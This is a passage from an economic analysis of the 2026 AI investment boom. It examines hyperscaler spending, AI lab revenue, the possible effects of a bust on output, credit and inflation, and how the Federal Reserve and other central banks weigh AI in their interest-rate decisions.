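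VoxEU's *Of AI bubbles and crashes* argues more hopefully that a bubble can do some good if investors fund it by buying shares. Shareholders may lose a lot, but a company does not go bankrupt because its share price falls. Policymakers should worry more if AI starts to rely on bank loans. The shift to debt since 2023 has weakened this argument, although some companies still raise money from shareholders. Meta was selling $35 billion of stock in October, according to Second Order by TKN's *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026).

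AI equipment also loses its value faster than a canal or a railway. After the original railway investors lost their money, others could still run trains on the tracks. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts the useful life of an AI chip at one to three years, because heavy use wears it out and newer chips do the same work more cheaply. Alphabet's accounts assume that servers and networking equipment last six years. A company that buys $60 billion of servers would deduct $10 billion a year from its profits if it assumed a six-year life, and $20 billion a year if it assumed three. Short lives could also make a bust shorter, because unneeded chips would wear out within a few years.

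### AI revenue and unmet demand

The best argument against an imminent bust is that AI revenue is growing very fast. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion a year at the start of 2026 to $105 billion a year in August. These figures are run rates, which scale up recent revenue to a full year.

By October, OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion, up from You and Bye's August figure of just over $40 billion but about $20 billion less than earlier press reports had suggested (Mills (2026), *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $81 billion at the end of the month (EconoTimes (2026), *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*). The two companies' combined total was about $131 billion.

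To recover the $755 billion they spend in 2026, the five hyperscalers need about $126 billion a year if the assets they buy last six years on average, or about $252 billion a year if they last three. These amounts don't cover electricity, staff or any profit, and spending in 2027 would add to them.

The two labs' revenue is not yet enough to justify the investment, but the comparison is very rough. Part of the capex is unrelated to AI, and the hyperscalers also earn money from other AI customers and from using AI in their own products. The investment will look much more reasonable if revenue triples again in 2027, but if growth slows sharply, the industry will have built more capacity than its customers need.

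Cloud companies say they could sell more computing power if they had it. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that demand still exceeded supply. Revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, grew by 48% over the year, up from 43% in the previous quarter. Google Cloud made an operating profit of $11.1 billion on revenue of $30.7 billion, so it is not growing by selling at a loss.

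A shortage of computing power can turn into a surplus. If customers want 100 units and only 80 exist, every data centre is full. But if companies are already building another 60, there will be 40 too many unless demand grows before they open. Microsoft's orders are a weak sign that demand could slow. 罗 reported that the company's contracted future revenue was 73% higher than a year earlier but had hardly changed since the previous quarter, and that new commercial bookings were down 12%.

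Some of the demand also comes from AI labs, which have committed to spending much further ahead than their customers have. Anthropic has commitments of $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing power and the infrastructure behind it. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate, so without further growth that year's commitments would exceed its revenue. It expects to incur a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, which implies about $117 billion a year after September 2027.

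Under some of these contracts, Anthropic has to pay even if it uses less computing power than it ordered. But its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Anthropic could easily afford the commitments if it keeps growing. More than half of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came in the last three.

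### What the investment implies about profits

Companies know more about their own orders than outsiders do, so their spending is some evidence that AI will be profitable. Wachter and Wachter tried to infer what productivity gains the hyperscalers must expect from how much they invest. They assumed that a company invests only if the last dollar at least breaks even, and that the amount of equipment it wants rises in proportion to expected productivity. Under these assumptions, the investment projected for 2027 makes sense only if AI raises productivity in the AI sector to about 2.7 times its earlier level.

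That level of productivity alone would add a total of about five percentage points to US economic growth by 2030. If further jumps of the same size follow, the total in the model rises to as much as 58 points. Wachter and Wachter note that the companies risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow along with their spending.

This is useful evidence about what companies believe, but it does not show whether they are investing too much, because the calculation assumes that they are not making a mistake. They could also be right about their own profits and still over-invest as a group. In the five-company contest, every company expects a profit and the last dollar each spends breaks even, but partly by taking business from the other four.

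The same reasoning implies that the boom could also end once companies have the equipment they want. Suppose a company has 100 servers and replaces 25 of them each year. AI makes servers more productive, and the company now wants 270. If it expands in one year, it has to buy 170 additional servers and 25 replacements. That is 195 in total, nearly eight times as many as before. The next year it only has to replace a quarter of 270, or about 68, so its orders fall by almost two thirds even though AI has worked as well as the company hoped.

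Real companies spread their purchases over several years, and another advance in AI could make them want more servers before they have finished. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) also stresses that if demand for computing power has risen permanently, companies will have to keep replacing a much larger stock of equipment. In the example, they would still buy 68 servers a year instead of 25. That would be good business for a chipmaker that had planned for it, but not for one that had built factories to supply 195.

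## What a sudden reversal would mean for inflation and interest rates

If AI companies suddenly cut their spending, total demand would fall, and inflation probably would too. A central bank would normally respond by cutting its policy rate, as the Federal Reserve did when the dotcom boom ended. Cutting would be harder in late 2026, because expensive energy is holding inflation above target and a slump in data centre construction would do little to lower oil prices.

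### Slump, recession or financial crisis

Press reports about an AI bust often treat three different outcomes as one. In an investment slump, companies build fewer data centres, and chipmakers, builders and their shareholders are hurt most. In a recession, output and employment fall across the economy, so restaurants and furniture shops lose customers too. In a financial crisis, lenders stop trusting borrowers, so even sound companies cannot get loans.

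The BIS makes its strongest case when it warns that disappointing returns could cause a "protracted investment bust", which it explains with a model of competing companies. Its evidence for a recession is mostly historical. All four earlier booms it describes ended in recession, but the BIS chose which booms to include, and its policy advice refers only to "downside risks to global growth".

The BIS is most tentative about a financial crisis. Share prices and corporate bonds would both have to fall sharply, a combination the BIS calls rare, though it happened in 2008 and March 2020. It says a repricing of risk has "the potential to be similarly disruptive". The headline of Landymore (2026), *IMF Warns That AI Bubble Could Take Down the Entire World Economy*, makes a much stronger claim, but the International Monetary Fund (IMF) passage quoted in the article says that growing debt could trigger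 a fall in share prices.

### Cancelled orders

Wachter and Wachter expected the five largest hyperscalers to spend $755 billion in 2026 and $1.09 trillion in 2027. If the companies instead cut their spending by a third in 2027, to about $505 billion, they would spend $250 billion less than in 2026. They would also spend $585 billion less than the forecast, which their suppliers may have been preparing for. That shortfall is about 1.9% of US GDP.

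US producers would lose only part of this. If all the data centres were in the United States and 60% of their cost went on imports, as in the earlier example, US output would be about 0.7% lower than expected. Foreign suppliers, mostly in Asia, would lose the rest.

Some of the workers and equipment would soon move to other uses. An electrician can move from a data centre to a hospital within weeks. But a factory that makes cooling systems for AI servers may have to redesign its products, and unused chips quickly become obsolete. The IMF's January *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026) lists obsolete equipment and the cost of moving workers and capital among the reasons a bust would reduce growth.

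### Household spending

Share prices would probably fall before most of the construction stopped, and the fall could damage the US economy more than the cancelled orders would.

The BIS plots the ratio of US households' shares and mutual funds to their annual disposable income since 2023, on a scale from 1.6 to 2.4. If the ratio is 2.2, a 20% fall in share prices equals a loss of 44% of a year's income. If households spend 3 cents a year less for each dollar lost, their spending falls by 1.3% of income. Disposable income is about three quarters of US GDP, so the drop in spending equals about 1% of GDP, although some of that spending would have gone on imports.

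The result depends heavily on how much households cut back, and the rates below are illustrative.

| Fall in share prices | Loss, % of a year's income | Spending cut at 1 cent per dollar, % of income | At 3 cents | At 5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 20% | 44 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 40% | 88 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 4.4 |

AI firms make up about 40% of the US market, so if other shares kept their value, AI shares would have to halve for the market to fall 20%. According to the BIS, global share prices fell almost as much, 19%, after the tariff increases of 2025, and 9% in the first weeks of the Iran war. They recovered quickly both times, so households had little reason to change their plans, but the loss after an AI bust could last for years.

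The BIS argues that a crash would reduce consumption more than in the past because US households now hold more of their wealth in shares. Its chart compares late 2025 with late 1998, more than a year before the dotcom boom peaked. Share prices rose a lot in 1999, so the gap between late 2025 and the eve of that crash is probably smaller than the chart shows. Rich households also own most of the shares, and they can often afford to keep spending after a loss.

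Foreign investors would lose money too. US companies make up about 64% of the MSCI Global index, which many investment funds track. If US shares fell by 20% and other shares did not move, a Dutch saver in such a fund would lose about 13%. If the dollar also fell by 10% against the euro, the loss would be about 18%.

### Lenders

When a company's share price falls, its debt becomes riskier because its owners have less wealth to lose before its lenders start losing money. Lenders then ask for higher interest or refuse to lend. The BIS finds that the extra interest companies pay tends to rise when share prices fall, especially for companies with weak credit ratings.

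The IMF reviewed 14 circular AI deals made since 2023 and counted about $300 billion of equity investment, $650 billion of debt and $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue, Landymore reported. If the companies that promised the revenue get into trouble, the debt loses value too. Ordinary bond funds are also more exposed than they were. Hyperscalers' share of new investment-grade bonds rose from less than 1% to 10% in two years, the IMF's managing director writes in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* (Georgieva, 2026).

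The direct losses might be manageable. Direct lending funds have about 15% of their portfolios in AI and other information technology companies. If a fifth of those loans defaulted and the funds recovered half the money, they would lose 1.5% of their portfolios.

However, investors might ask for their money back before finding out. A fund would then have to sell loans or stop making new ones, and a packaging company with no connection to AI might be unable to renew its loan. The BIS reports that some funds aimed at individual investors have already had to sell assets to meet such requests. These funds lend mainly to small and medium-sized firms, which create a large share of new jobs. Banks could also lose money because they lend to the funds.

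Atsi Sheth, the chief credit officer at Moody's Ratings, is less worried, pointing out that the large hyperscalers entered this boom with plenty of cash, according to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal report. That cash makes a default by Microsoft or Alphabet unlikely, but it would not help a contractor whose orders they cancelled.

### Exporters

Countries that sell AI hardware would lose orders even if their companies and households had never borrowed to invest in AI. In October, the IMF raised its growth forecasts for South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand because of this trade (Lawder, 2026, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*). The United States and China account for more than three quarters of net demand for imported AI equipment (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*),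 so a slump in those two countries would leave exporters with few other buyers.

South Korea's exports in September were more than 80% higher than a year earlier. Hernández de Cos said in September that the country's five largest exporters earned 43% of its export income in early 2026, up from 27% two years before.

Much of the increase came from higher prices, which could fall faster than quantities. Suppose a chipmaker sells 100 chips at $100 each. Demand then falls, and it sells 80 chips at $50 each. Production falls by 20%, but revenue falls by 60%, from $10,000 to $4,000. Real GDP would reflect only the fall in production, so profits and tax revenue could fall much more than real GDP. Households might lose less, because the exporters kept much of the gain.

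Income from AI exports has also helped some Asian economies pay for expensive oil. If they lost that income while oil was still above $100 a barrel, their currencies would probably fall and imported fuel would cost even more. Hernández de Cos also raised the possibility that export windfalls are feeding asset bubbles in some of these countries, and those bubbles could burst at the same time.

### What the IMF expects from a bust

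The IMF has estimated how much an AI bust would slow the world economy. In January it cited a scenario from the previous October in which AI shares fall moderately and borrowing becomes harder in general. Its October 2026 forecasts included three AI scenarios, which 凤凰网 describes. The IMF does not say which is most likely.

| Scenario | What happens | Effect on growth |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate correction (October 2025) | AI shares fall moderately and financial conditions tighten | World growth 0.4% lower in 2026 |
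| Successful AI (October 2026) | AI raises productivity and inflation stays under control | Strong growth |
| Supply bottleneck (October 2026) | AI works, but chipmakers and other suppliers cannot keep up, so inflation and interest rates rise | Slower at first, with productivity gains later |
| Bust (October 2026) | AI or its profits disappoint, US investment and Asian exports fall, share prices crash and the dollar weakens | World growth in 2028 up to 1.3 percentage points lower |

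posttoday's *IMF เตือนหุ้น AI ร่วงหนัก* (2026), a Thai news report, gives the effect of a bust as world GDP 1.1% below forecast in 2028. The figures may measure different things, but both imply a loss of a little over 1%.

For comparison, the IMF estimated that the closure of the Strait of Hormuz reduced world growth in 2026 by about 0.3 percentage points, after countries found other supplies and used up stocks. Without those responses, the loss would have been 0.9 points, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). An AI bust at the upper end of the IMF's range would reduce growth by more than either estimate.

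The world economy could still grow during a bust. The IMF forecasts growth of 3.4% in 2027. If growth would otherwise be the same in 2028, a bust would lower it to about 2.1%. Some countries could be in recession while others kept growing. Georgieva also describes a severe case in which losses spread through indebted AI companies and across borders, but she gives no figure for it.

The same is roughly true of the United States on its own. The examples above imply a loss of about 0.7% of GDP from cancelled orders and a little under 1% from lower household spending. The IMF forecasts US growth of 2.3% in 2027, so growth would be well below 1% but probably still positive. A credit squeeze could turn that into a recession, though a prompt rate cut might prevent that. The calculation is somewhat too pessimistic, because the IMF's forecast already assumes that demand for AI will moderate.

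### Why a bust would lower inflation

Weaker spending would hold down prices and pay, though perhaps not by much. If each percentage-point change in the output gap changes inflation by 0.2 points, as in the earlier illustration, a 1.6% loss of output would lower inflation by about 0.3 points.

An end to the rise in chip prices could lower US core PCE inflation by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points, the amount Goldman Sachs estimated AI was adding in mid-2026. The effect would be larger if new chip factories opened just as the hyperscalers stopped ordering chips.

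Together, these effects might take about 0.6 percentage points off inflation. US core PCE inflation was 3.4% in May, so a bust of this size would leave it at about 2.8%, still above the 2% target. A deep recession would lower it further.

The effect on inflation also depends on why investors were disappointed. The IMF's April 2026 *World Economic Outlook* warned that competition could reduce AI companies' profits enough to cause a bust "even if productivity gains are realized". Shareholders would lose money, but accountants and programmers would still have cheap AI. The economy's capacity would keep growing while spending fell, so inflation would drop more than if the productivity gains had not arrived.

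If AI turned out to be much less useful than people had hoped, potential output would be lower than the central bank had thought. In Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan's model, inflation stays high in this case. The central bank would have less reason to cut its rate than the fall in growth alone would suggest.

### What could delay rate cuts

The Taylor rule from the earlier examples shows how energy prices could limit rate cuts in a bust. Suppose the natural rate (r-star) is 1%, output is at potential and inflation is 3.4%. The rule gives a policy rate of 5.1%. If a bust then lowers output to 1.6% below potential, the rule gives 4.3%. It gives 3.4% only when inflation later falls to 2.8%.

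The total cut is 1.7 percentage points, but the central bank may not start at 5.1%. If it has looked through the energy shock and kept its rate at 4%, it is already below the rule's rate for just after the bust. If it followed the rule, it would wait for inflation to fall before cutting, while people lost their jobs. If r-star fell because fewer companies wanted to borrow to build data centres, that would justify an earlier cut.

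Inflation could take a long time to fall. The ceasefire that had made the BIS more optimistic in June was brief, and energy prices rose again afterwards, as *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃* (后, 2026) reported. In October the IMF assumed that the Strait of Hormuz would not reopen until March 2027. It forecast global inflation of 4.7% in 2026 and did not expect core inflation to return to 2% until the end of 2027 in Japan and Britain, and the middle of 2028 in the United States and the euro area, according to Xinhua.

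A falling currency could also delay interest rate cuts. In the IMF's bust scenario the dollar weakens, presumably because foreigners want to buy fewer American shares. If imports make up 15% of household spending, the currency falls by 10% and importers pass on half of the extra cost, consumer prices rise by 0.75%. In the first year, that would outweigh the 0.6-point fall in inflation from the bust. The effect would probably be smaller in the United States, because foreign companies set many of their US prices in dollars and tend to change them slowly.

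This problem may be worse for emerging economies. Frightened investors tend to move money to countries they consider safe, so a central bank that cuts its rate to help exporters could speed up the fall of its currency. The BIS recommends that these countries keep enough foreign currency in reserve and intervene in the currency market with care, which gives them a way to slow the fall without raising rates.

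A one-time rise in import prices would matter less if people still trusted the central bank to bring inflation back to target. Without that trust, even a central bank sure that the bust would lower inflation might wait for evidence before cutting interest rates.

### If rate rises come first

The BIS also describes the opposite order, in which a central bank raises its rate to contain inflation and share prices fall as a result. The $50 share in the earlier example, priced for a return of 8%, would fall by a third to about $33 if higher interest rates led investors to want 9%, even if they were still as optimistic about AI.

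The IMF's bottleneck scenario could lead to a bust, which the IMF presents as a separate scenario. Chip shortages would raise inflation, central banks would raise rates, and heavily indebted AI companies would find it harder to refinance. A central bank should probably not treat the two scenarios as alternatives.

A central bank that had raised its rate before share prices fell would have more room to cut it afterwards. But it would have to cut while inflation was still high, and people might conclude that it would always stop fighting inflation when share prices fell. If it refused to cut, it could turn the fall in share prices into a recession.

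High public debt could make this choice worse. In June, Hernández de Cos presented research on 11 euro area countries which found that prices fell less after a rate rise in countries with high public debt. One possible reason is that the government pays more interest to its bondholders, who spend some of it. Central banks in heavily indebted countries might therefore have to raise rates further to reduce inflation by the same amount, which would increase the risk of a crash. Output also appeared to fall more in those countries, but the difference was not statistically significant.

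Georgieva said on 6 November that central banks facing inflation should consider a possible AI-led slowdown, according to EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Says Central Banks Must Weigh an AI Growth Slowdown*. Technology shares were falling worldwide that week. posttoday attributed part of the fall to fears that the Democrats' election victory would bring new restrictions on AI and data centres, so a crash could also start for reasons unrelated to interest rates or profits.

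### The Federal Reserve in 2001

Investment in information technology has reached its largest share of the US economy since 2001, according to *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom* (Adrian and Gourinchas, 2026). The dotcom bust is therefore the natural comparison for the Federal Reserve.

The Fed had been raising its policy rate since June 1999 when technology shares peaked in March 2000, and the rate reached 6.5% that May. On 3 January 2001 the Fed cut it by half a percentage point without waiting for its next scheduled meeting. By December it had cut the rate 11 times, to 1.75%, and in June 2003 it lowered it to 1%.

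The recession lasted from March to November 2001 and was mild. US consumer price inflation fell from 3.4% in 2000 to 1.6% in 2002, so the Fed did not have to choose between fighting inflation and supporting the economy. Its later rate cuts were a response to the terrorist attacks of September 2001 as well as to the end of a technology boom.

Rate cuts did not revive the technology boom of the late 1990s. Business investment kept falling through 2002 because companies that already had too much equipment had little reason to borrow for more, even at low rates. Unemployment rose until the middle of 2003. The cuts helped mainly by encouraging people to buy houses and cars. After an AI bust, lower rates would probably again support housebuilding more than data centre construction.

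The Fed cut its rate by 4.75 percentage points in 2001 and may not be able to do so again. A central bank with a 4% rate could not cut that much without going below zero. It would have enough room to respond to a mild bust, which might call for a cut of less than two points, but perhaps not to a severe one.

Private credit funds also do much more of the lending to smaller firms than they did in 2001. Investors lost heavily on technology shares and telecommunications bonds then, but most US banks remained sound and could pass on the Fed's rate cuts to their customers. If investors were withdrawing money from private credit funds, a lower policy rate would make loans cheaper for firms that could get them, but the funds would still have less to lend.

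### Public debt and bond markets

In 2001 the US government had a budget surplus and owed the public about a third of GDP. It now has a large deficit and owes about 100% of GDP. Hernández de Cos said in June that public debt in many economies was close to its highest level since the Second World War.

A bust would increase this debt, because governments would collect less tax and pay more in unemployment benefits. They could also cut taxes or raise spending to support demand, as the US government did in 2001, but investors might ask for higher interest to lend them the money. Government bond yields usually fall when share prices crash, because investors want something safe, but yields might not fall this time. Kurtenbach reported that Athanasios Vamvakidis, an IMF official, listed rising bond yields and a fall in AI shares as separate risks.

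Hedge funds could make a rise in yields worse. They buy government bonds largely with borrowed money, using the bonds as security for very short loans. A fund that puts up $2 of its own money for every $100 of bonds loses half of that money if bond prices fall by 1%. Its lenders may then ask for more security, and a fund that cannot provide it has to sell bonds, which lowers prices further. Hernández de Cos said that some lenders did not require funds to put up any of their own money.

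He cited an estimate that severe stress in the US government bond market is about ten times as likely within three months when public debt is very high as when it is very low. Even the higher probability is small, since the chart's scale ends at 5%. The estimate uses data from July 2011 to January 2024, a period with few episodes of such stress.

If the market did stop working, the central bank would probably have to buy bonds. That could be awkward with inflation above target, because the central bank would be creating money while keeping its policy rate high enough to restrain spending. In 2022, when pension funds were forced to sell government bonds, the Bank of England bought bonds for less than three weeks and kept raising its policy rate. Hernández de Cos considers this a good example because the purchases were temporary and limited to one problem. He also suggests that central banks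 could lend to non-bank investors in such a crisis instead of buying bonds, provided regulation limits the risks.

Buying bonds would be less likely to work if investors were selling because they doubted that the government could control its debt. Research on 40 economies shows that when such doubts raise bond yields, the currency tends to fall and prices tend to rise at first, even though output is already falling. Later, the weak economy tends to bring inflation down. If the central bank cut its rate as soon as output fell, it could add to the initial rise in prices, but waiting for inflation to fall would make the downturn worse.

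## How central banks have responded

The BIS found that by 29 May, a month before it published its report, market prices implied interest rate increases in the United States, the euro area, Britain and Canada. On 27 February, the day before the war in Iran began, they had implied cuts or no change.

The BIS attributes this change to the war and the inflation that followed. AI cannot explain much of it, because the AI boom was already well under way in February. AI may have contributed a little, since the BIS thinks confidence in AI spending was one reason share prices recovered so quickly after the war began, and a central bank can more easily raise its rate when the economy looks strong.

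Investors expected rate increases smaller than the expected rise in inflation, so real short-term rates fell that spring, according to the BIS. A central bank could therefore raise its rate and still restrain spending less than before the war.

A few central banks had raised rates before the war. The Bank of Japan did so because real interest rates were low, and the central banks of Australia and Colombia did so because of domestic inflation. The BIS does not mention AI as a reason for any of these increases.

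### Warsh's case for lower rates

Before becoming chair of the Federal Reserve in May, Kevin Warsh argued that AI could do much to lower inflation (Schmedders, 2026, *Why the Fed is not ready to bet on AI just yet*). If AI makes the economy more efficient, the economy can grow faster without pushing up prices, and the Fed may be able to lower its policy rate.

Warsh expects more from AI than from most new technologies because it may speed up invention. If AI helps people come up with more ideas, he said in San Francisco on 16 November, "growth could be sustained at a level substantially higher than the long-run average" (Rugaber 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*).

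Warsh (2026) called AI "potentially a new factor of production" in *In Our Time*, presented in August at the Kansas City Fed's annual conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. If AI joined labour and capital in this role, the economy's capacity could grow quickly even if the workforce barely grew. He said the two leading AI labs were selling more than $100 billion of tokens a year, over 500% more than a year earlier. Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI companies use to measure and charge for the use of their models. These sales are good evidence that customers find AI worth paying for, but they do not measure how much more those customers produce.

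AI can justify lower rates only if it raises productivity growth substantially and durably, and soon enough to matter for today's decisions. Warsh asked at Jackson Hole whether AI would bring a "significant, sustained rise in productivity across the economy" and, if so, when, without claiming to know the answer.

Capacity also has to grow faster than spending. That depends partly on whether future AI models will need even more capital or will help find a "capital-light solution", another question Warsh raised. If companies could build better models with fewer data centres, investment would slow while productivity kept rising, which would be close to ideal for a central bank that wanted to cut rates.

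The last condition is that the natural rate (r-star) must not rise enough to cancel out the benefit. Warsh did not discuss r-star in the Jackson Hole speech, although his colleagues' strongest argument against him concerns it.

Levin (2026), in *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*, calls Warsh's view a long-run bet at a time when AI is adding to inflation. Warsh has mostly kept that view separate from his decisions in office. He set up a task force on productivity and jobs, but said at Jackson Hole that its recommendations would "have no bearing on decisions we make in the current policy conjuncture". In an October speech in Bangkok, he also acknowledged the near-term problem, linking the surge in AI investment to inflation pressure, according to Almazora (2026), in *Warsh touts US economic resilience, keeps coy on next rate move*.

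Fed Chair Kevin Warsh has also paid more attention to AI's risks. In July he told a congressional committee that AI was a "huge opportunity" and had not displaced workers so far, according to FedScoop's *Fed chair says AI 'hasn't displaced workers' so far, has boosted productivity* (2026). By November he was describing three scenarios, which he called illustrations, not forecasts. Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) summarises them.

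In the best scenario, growth stays above its long-run average, the economy remains close to full employment, and workers share in the gains. In the second, growth is also fast, but automation pushes unemployment above the level consistent with full employment. The third is a bust in which AI investments earn less than expected, share prices fall and unemployment rises.

The Fed would have a reason to cut its rate in the second and third scenarios, because people would be out of work. In the first, the right rate would depend on whether capacity or spending grew faster. Many of Warsh's colleagues think that building data centres is already raising prices, which none of the three scenarios describes. Rugaber noted that Warsh did not mention inflation in the speech.

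The speech opened a conference organised by the task force, where technology executives described large productivity gains. The investor Marc Andreessen warned there that regulation could limit AI's effect on the economy (Brown, 2026, *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy*). Executives can see changes inside their companies long before statisticians can, so the Fed is right to ask them. But they also profit when people believe in AI, and a large gain at a software company may be weak evidence of gains at hospitals or building sites.

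### Why other Fed officials see no reason to cut

In February, when Warsh was still a nominee, two senior Fed officials had challenged the case for lower rates. Governor Michael Barr did not expect the AI boom to be a reason to lower the policy rate, and Vice Chair Philip Jefferson thought a lasting rise in productivity growth could raise the neutral rate. GMT8 Press' *Federal Reserve officials warn that AI-driven productivity gains could push up neutral* (2026) noted that this put them at odds with both Warsh and the Trump administration.

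Jefferson returned to the argument in two speeches in November. In the first, on the 13th, he said that permanently faster productivity growth might make companies want to invest more, and that the borrowing this required would raise interest rates. Rugaber reports that Jefferson thought this could happen even if inflation declined.

In his second speech, six days later, Jefferson told a conference held by Brazil's central bank that the AI buildout is currently "exerting upward pressure on demand and inflation." He said higher productivity might lower prices, but only "in the future", and did not estimate when. Schneider (2026) reported the speech for Reuters in *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*.

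Together, the two speeches leave much less room for lower rates than Warsh's earlier argument did. AI raises inflation while companies are building, and it may raise r-star once the productivity gains arrive.

The Fed could still cut its rate eventually. Suppose AI raises r-star from 1% to 1.5% and inflation returns to 2%. The neutral policy rate would then be 3.5%, below the 3.75–4% range the Fed had in November. Without AI it would have been 3%. Jefferson and Warsh could therefore both be partly right, with rates lower than in 2026 but higher than they would have been without AI.

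Several other Fed policymakers said in early November that data centres were adding to inflation through their demand for chips, electricity and copper, according to Rugaber.

If AI is adding to inflation, the Fed also has to consider how well raising interest rates would reduce it. In October 2025, Jerome Powell, Warsh's predecessor, called AI investment one of the big sources of US growth but did not think it was "particularly interest rate sensitive", according to a table of officials' statements compiled by Yardeni Research (2026).

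Suppose a cloud company expects a data centre to earn 20% a year and can borrow at 6%. If the rate rises to 7%, the company still expects a large profit, so it goes ahead. A family with a $300,000 mortgage at the same rates would pay $3,000 a year more in interest and might not buy the house. The higher rate does reduce total spending, but mostly by reducing housebuilding, which did not cause the shortage of chips.

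Warsh's description of the economy in August fits this. He said housing and agriculture were showing strains while business investment was rising rapidly. Powell's remark may be less accurate now that AI companies depend more on borrowed money.

### The case for waiting

The ECB held its annual forum in Sintra, Portugal, from 29 June to 1 July, starting the day after the BIS published its report. AI came up in nearly every discussion, including those on immigration and climate, according to Reuters' *AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026).

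Warsh was the most enthusiastic of the central bankers quoted. The Pulse of NH's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh says US likely 'big winner' in AI race* (2026) reported that he thought AI would probably make the United States a "big winner in the medium-term". Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada, pointed out that there had been a dotcom bubble even though the internet turned out better than anyone imagined. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, was more concerned with cyberattacks, and asked whether one financial institution should be able to take over another's basic functions during a disruption.

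Warsh and Macklem also sat on the main policy panel, with ECB President Christine Lagarde and Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey. The Next Web's *AI's hopes and fears take over the world's big central-bank gathering* (2026) reports that most policymakers thought it would be risky to cut rates in anticipation of productivity gains from AI that had not yet arrived, especially when demand was already strong. They were much less sure about the long run and thought it was too early to know what AI would do.

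In a speech after the Iran war began, Lane, the ECB's chief economist, questioned the standard argument that people will spend AI's gains before they arrive. He thought it "hardly realistic" to assume that households know how large the gains will be or how long they will last. People are more likely to learn gradually and adjust their spending slowly, which would make the early rise in inflation much smaller.

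Fed Governor Christopher Waller had made a similar objection. When the Chicago Fed added it to its model, the direction of the results did not change. But Lane adds that households do not know whether they will share in the gains, so they could reasonably save more. He also expects demand to grow more slowly if most of the income goes to the owners of capital.

Lane also thinks AI will put upward pressure on energy prices until energy supply catches up with the demand from computing. Suppose a region produces 100 units of electricity, of which data centres use 4. If their use grows by 25% a year, they need 1 more unit in the first year, and homes and factories might need another 1. The grid must then add 2 units to supply everyone. If it adds only 1, the price rises until somebody uses less. The next year, data centres need another 1.25 units, so adding 2 units again will not be enough unless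 demand from other users grows by less than it did in the first year.

By this reasoning, a central bank needs to follow the construction of power stations as well as sales of chips, because the same number of new data centres could raise inflation in one country but not in another with spare electricity. Lane notes that prolonged high energy prices could slow the development and adoption of new AI models, so the combined effect of the Iran war and AI on inflation is not simply the sum of the two.

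Lane is equally unsure about r-star. It should rise for a time and then fall back if AI stops raising growth once it has spread through the economy, but stay higher if AI permanently speeds up innovation. ECB staff estimates of r-star for the euro area had hardly changed since 2024, although the top of their range had risen by a quarter of a percentage point. Lane attributed that rise to higher long-term market rates, partly caused by expected government spending and the ECB's smaller presence in the bond market.

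R-star could fall in Europe while AI raises it elsewhere. Lane describes a scenario in which investors move money to the United States and China, and European firms license American AI instead of building their own. European incomes might still be high, but companies would want to borrow less at home. This is nearly the opposite of the concern in Silicon Continent that the US boom would raise European interest rates without raising European growth. The outcome depends largely on how freely capital moves. If European savers can easily lend to American companies, European borrowers will have to pay similar rates.

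Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, also thinks it is too early to be sure how AI affects productivity. In February, in *The AI Moment?*, Daly (2026) recommended looking for early signs in businesses as well as in official data, which is close to what the task force is now doing.

### What the Federal Reserve decided

The Fed held its policy rate in July, raised it in September and held it again in October. All three decisions are easier to explain with inflation, energy prices and jobs than with AI.

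In July, the rate-setting committee agreed unanimously that inflation was too high. Warsh said at Jackson Hole that a "good majority" nevertheless preferred to wait for more information, especially about supply chains, investment flows and geopolitics. Investment flows presumably include AI, but he did not single it out.

In a speech a month later, he made a strong case for a rate increase. PCE prices had risen by 3.7% over 12 months. Unemployment was 4.1%, which he considered consistent with full employment, so the Fed had little reason to keep rates low to protect jobs.

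Inflation was also broad. Warsh reported that 54% of the goods and services in the PCE basket had risen in price by more than 3% over the year, compared with 32% in the two decades before the pandemic. Expensive chips and petrol cannot directly explain all of that. Goldman Sachs estimated that AI had added 0.3 percentage points to core inflation by May. Without that contribution, inflation would still have been well above 3%.

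The Fed's rate increase in September was its first in more than three years. CBS News' *What the Fed's interest rate hike reveals about Warsh, Trump and inflation* (2026) presented it as a sign of how hard inflation was to control while the Iran war continued.

The Fed then kept its rate at 3.75–4% on 28 October. In *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026), Warsh said that energy and related prices had risen again in recent weeks and that the Fed had to stop such increases from spreading through the economy. In describing a strong economy, he said that high-tech investment was leading an acceleration in capital spending. Two committee members, Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack, wanted a quarter-point increase, according to Central Banking's *Fed holds rates as Warsh cuts number of meetings* (2026).

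AI probably had some indirect influence on these decisions. Investment in equipment and intangible assets such as software had grown by about 9% over the year to August, and Warsh attributed more than half of 2026's growth in capital spending to AI. Without AI investment, the economy would have been weaker and the case for raising rates less clear. But inflation was high and unemployment was low, so a central bank could easily have made the same decisions without considering AI.

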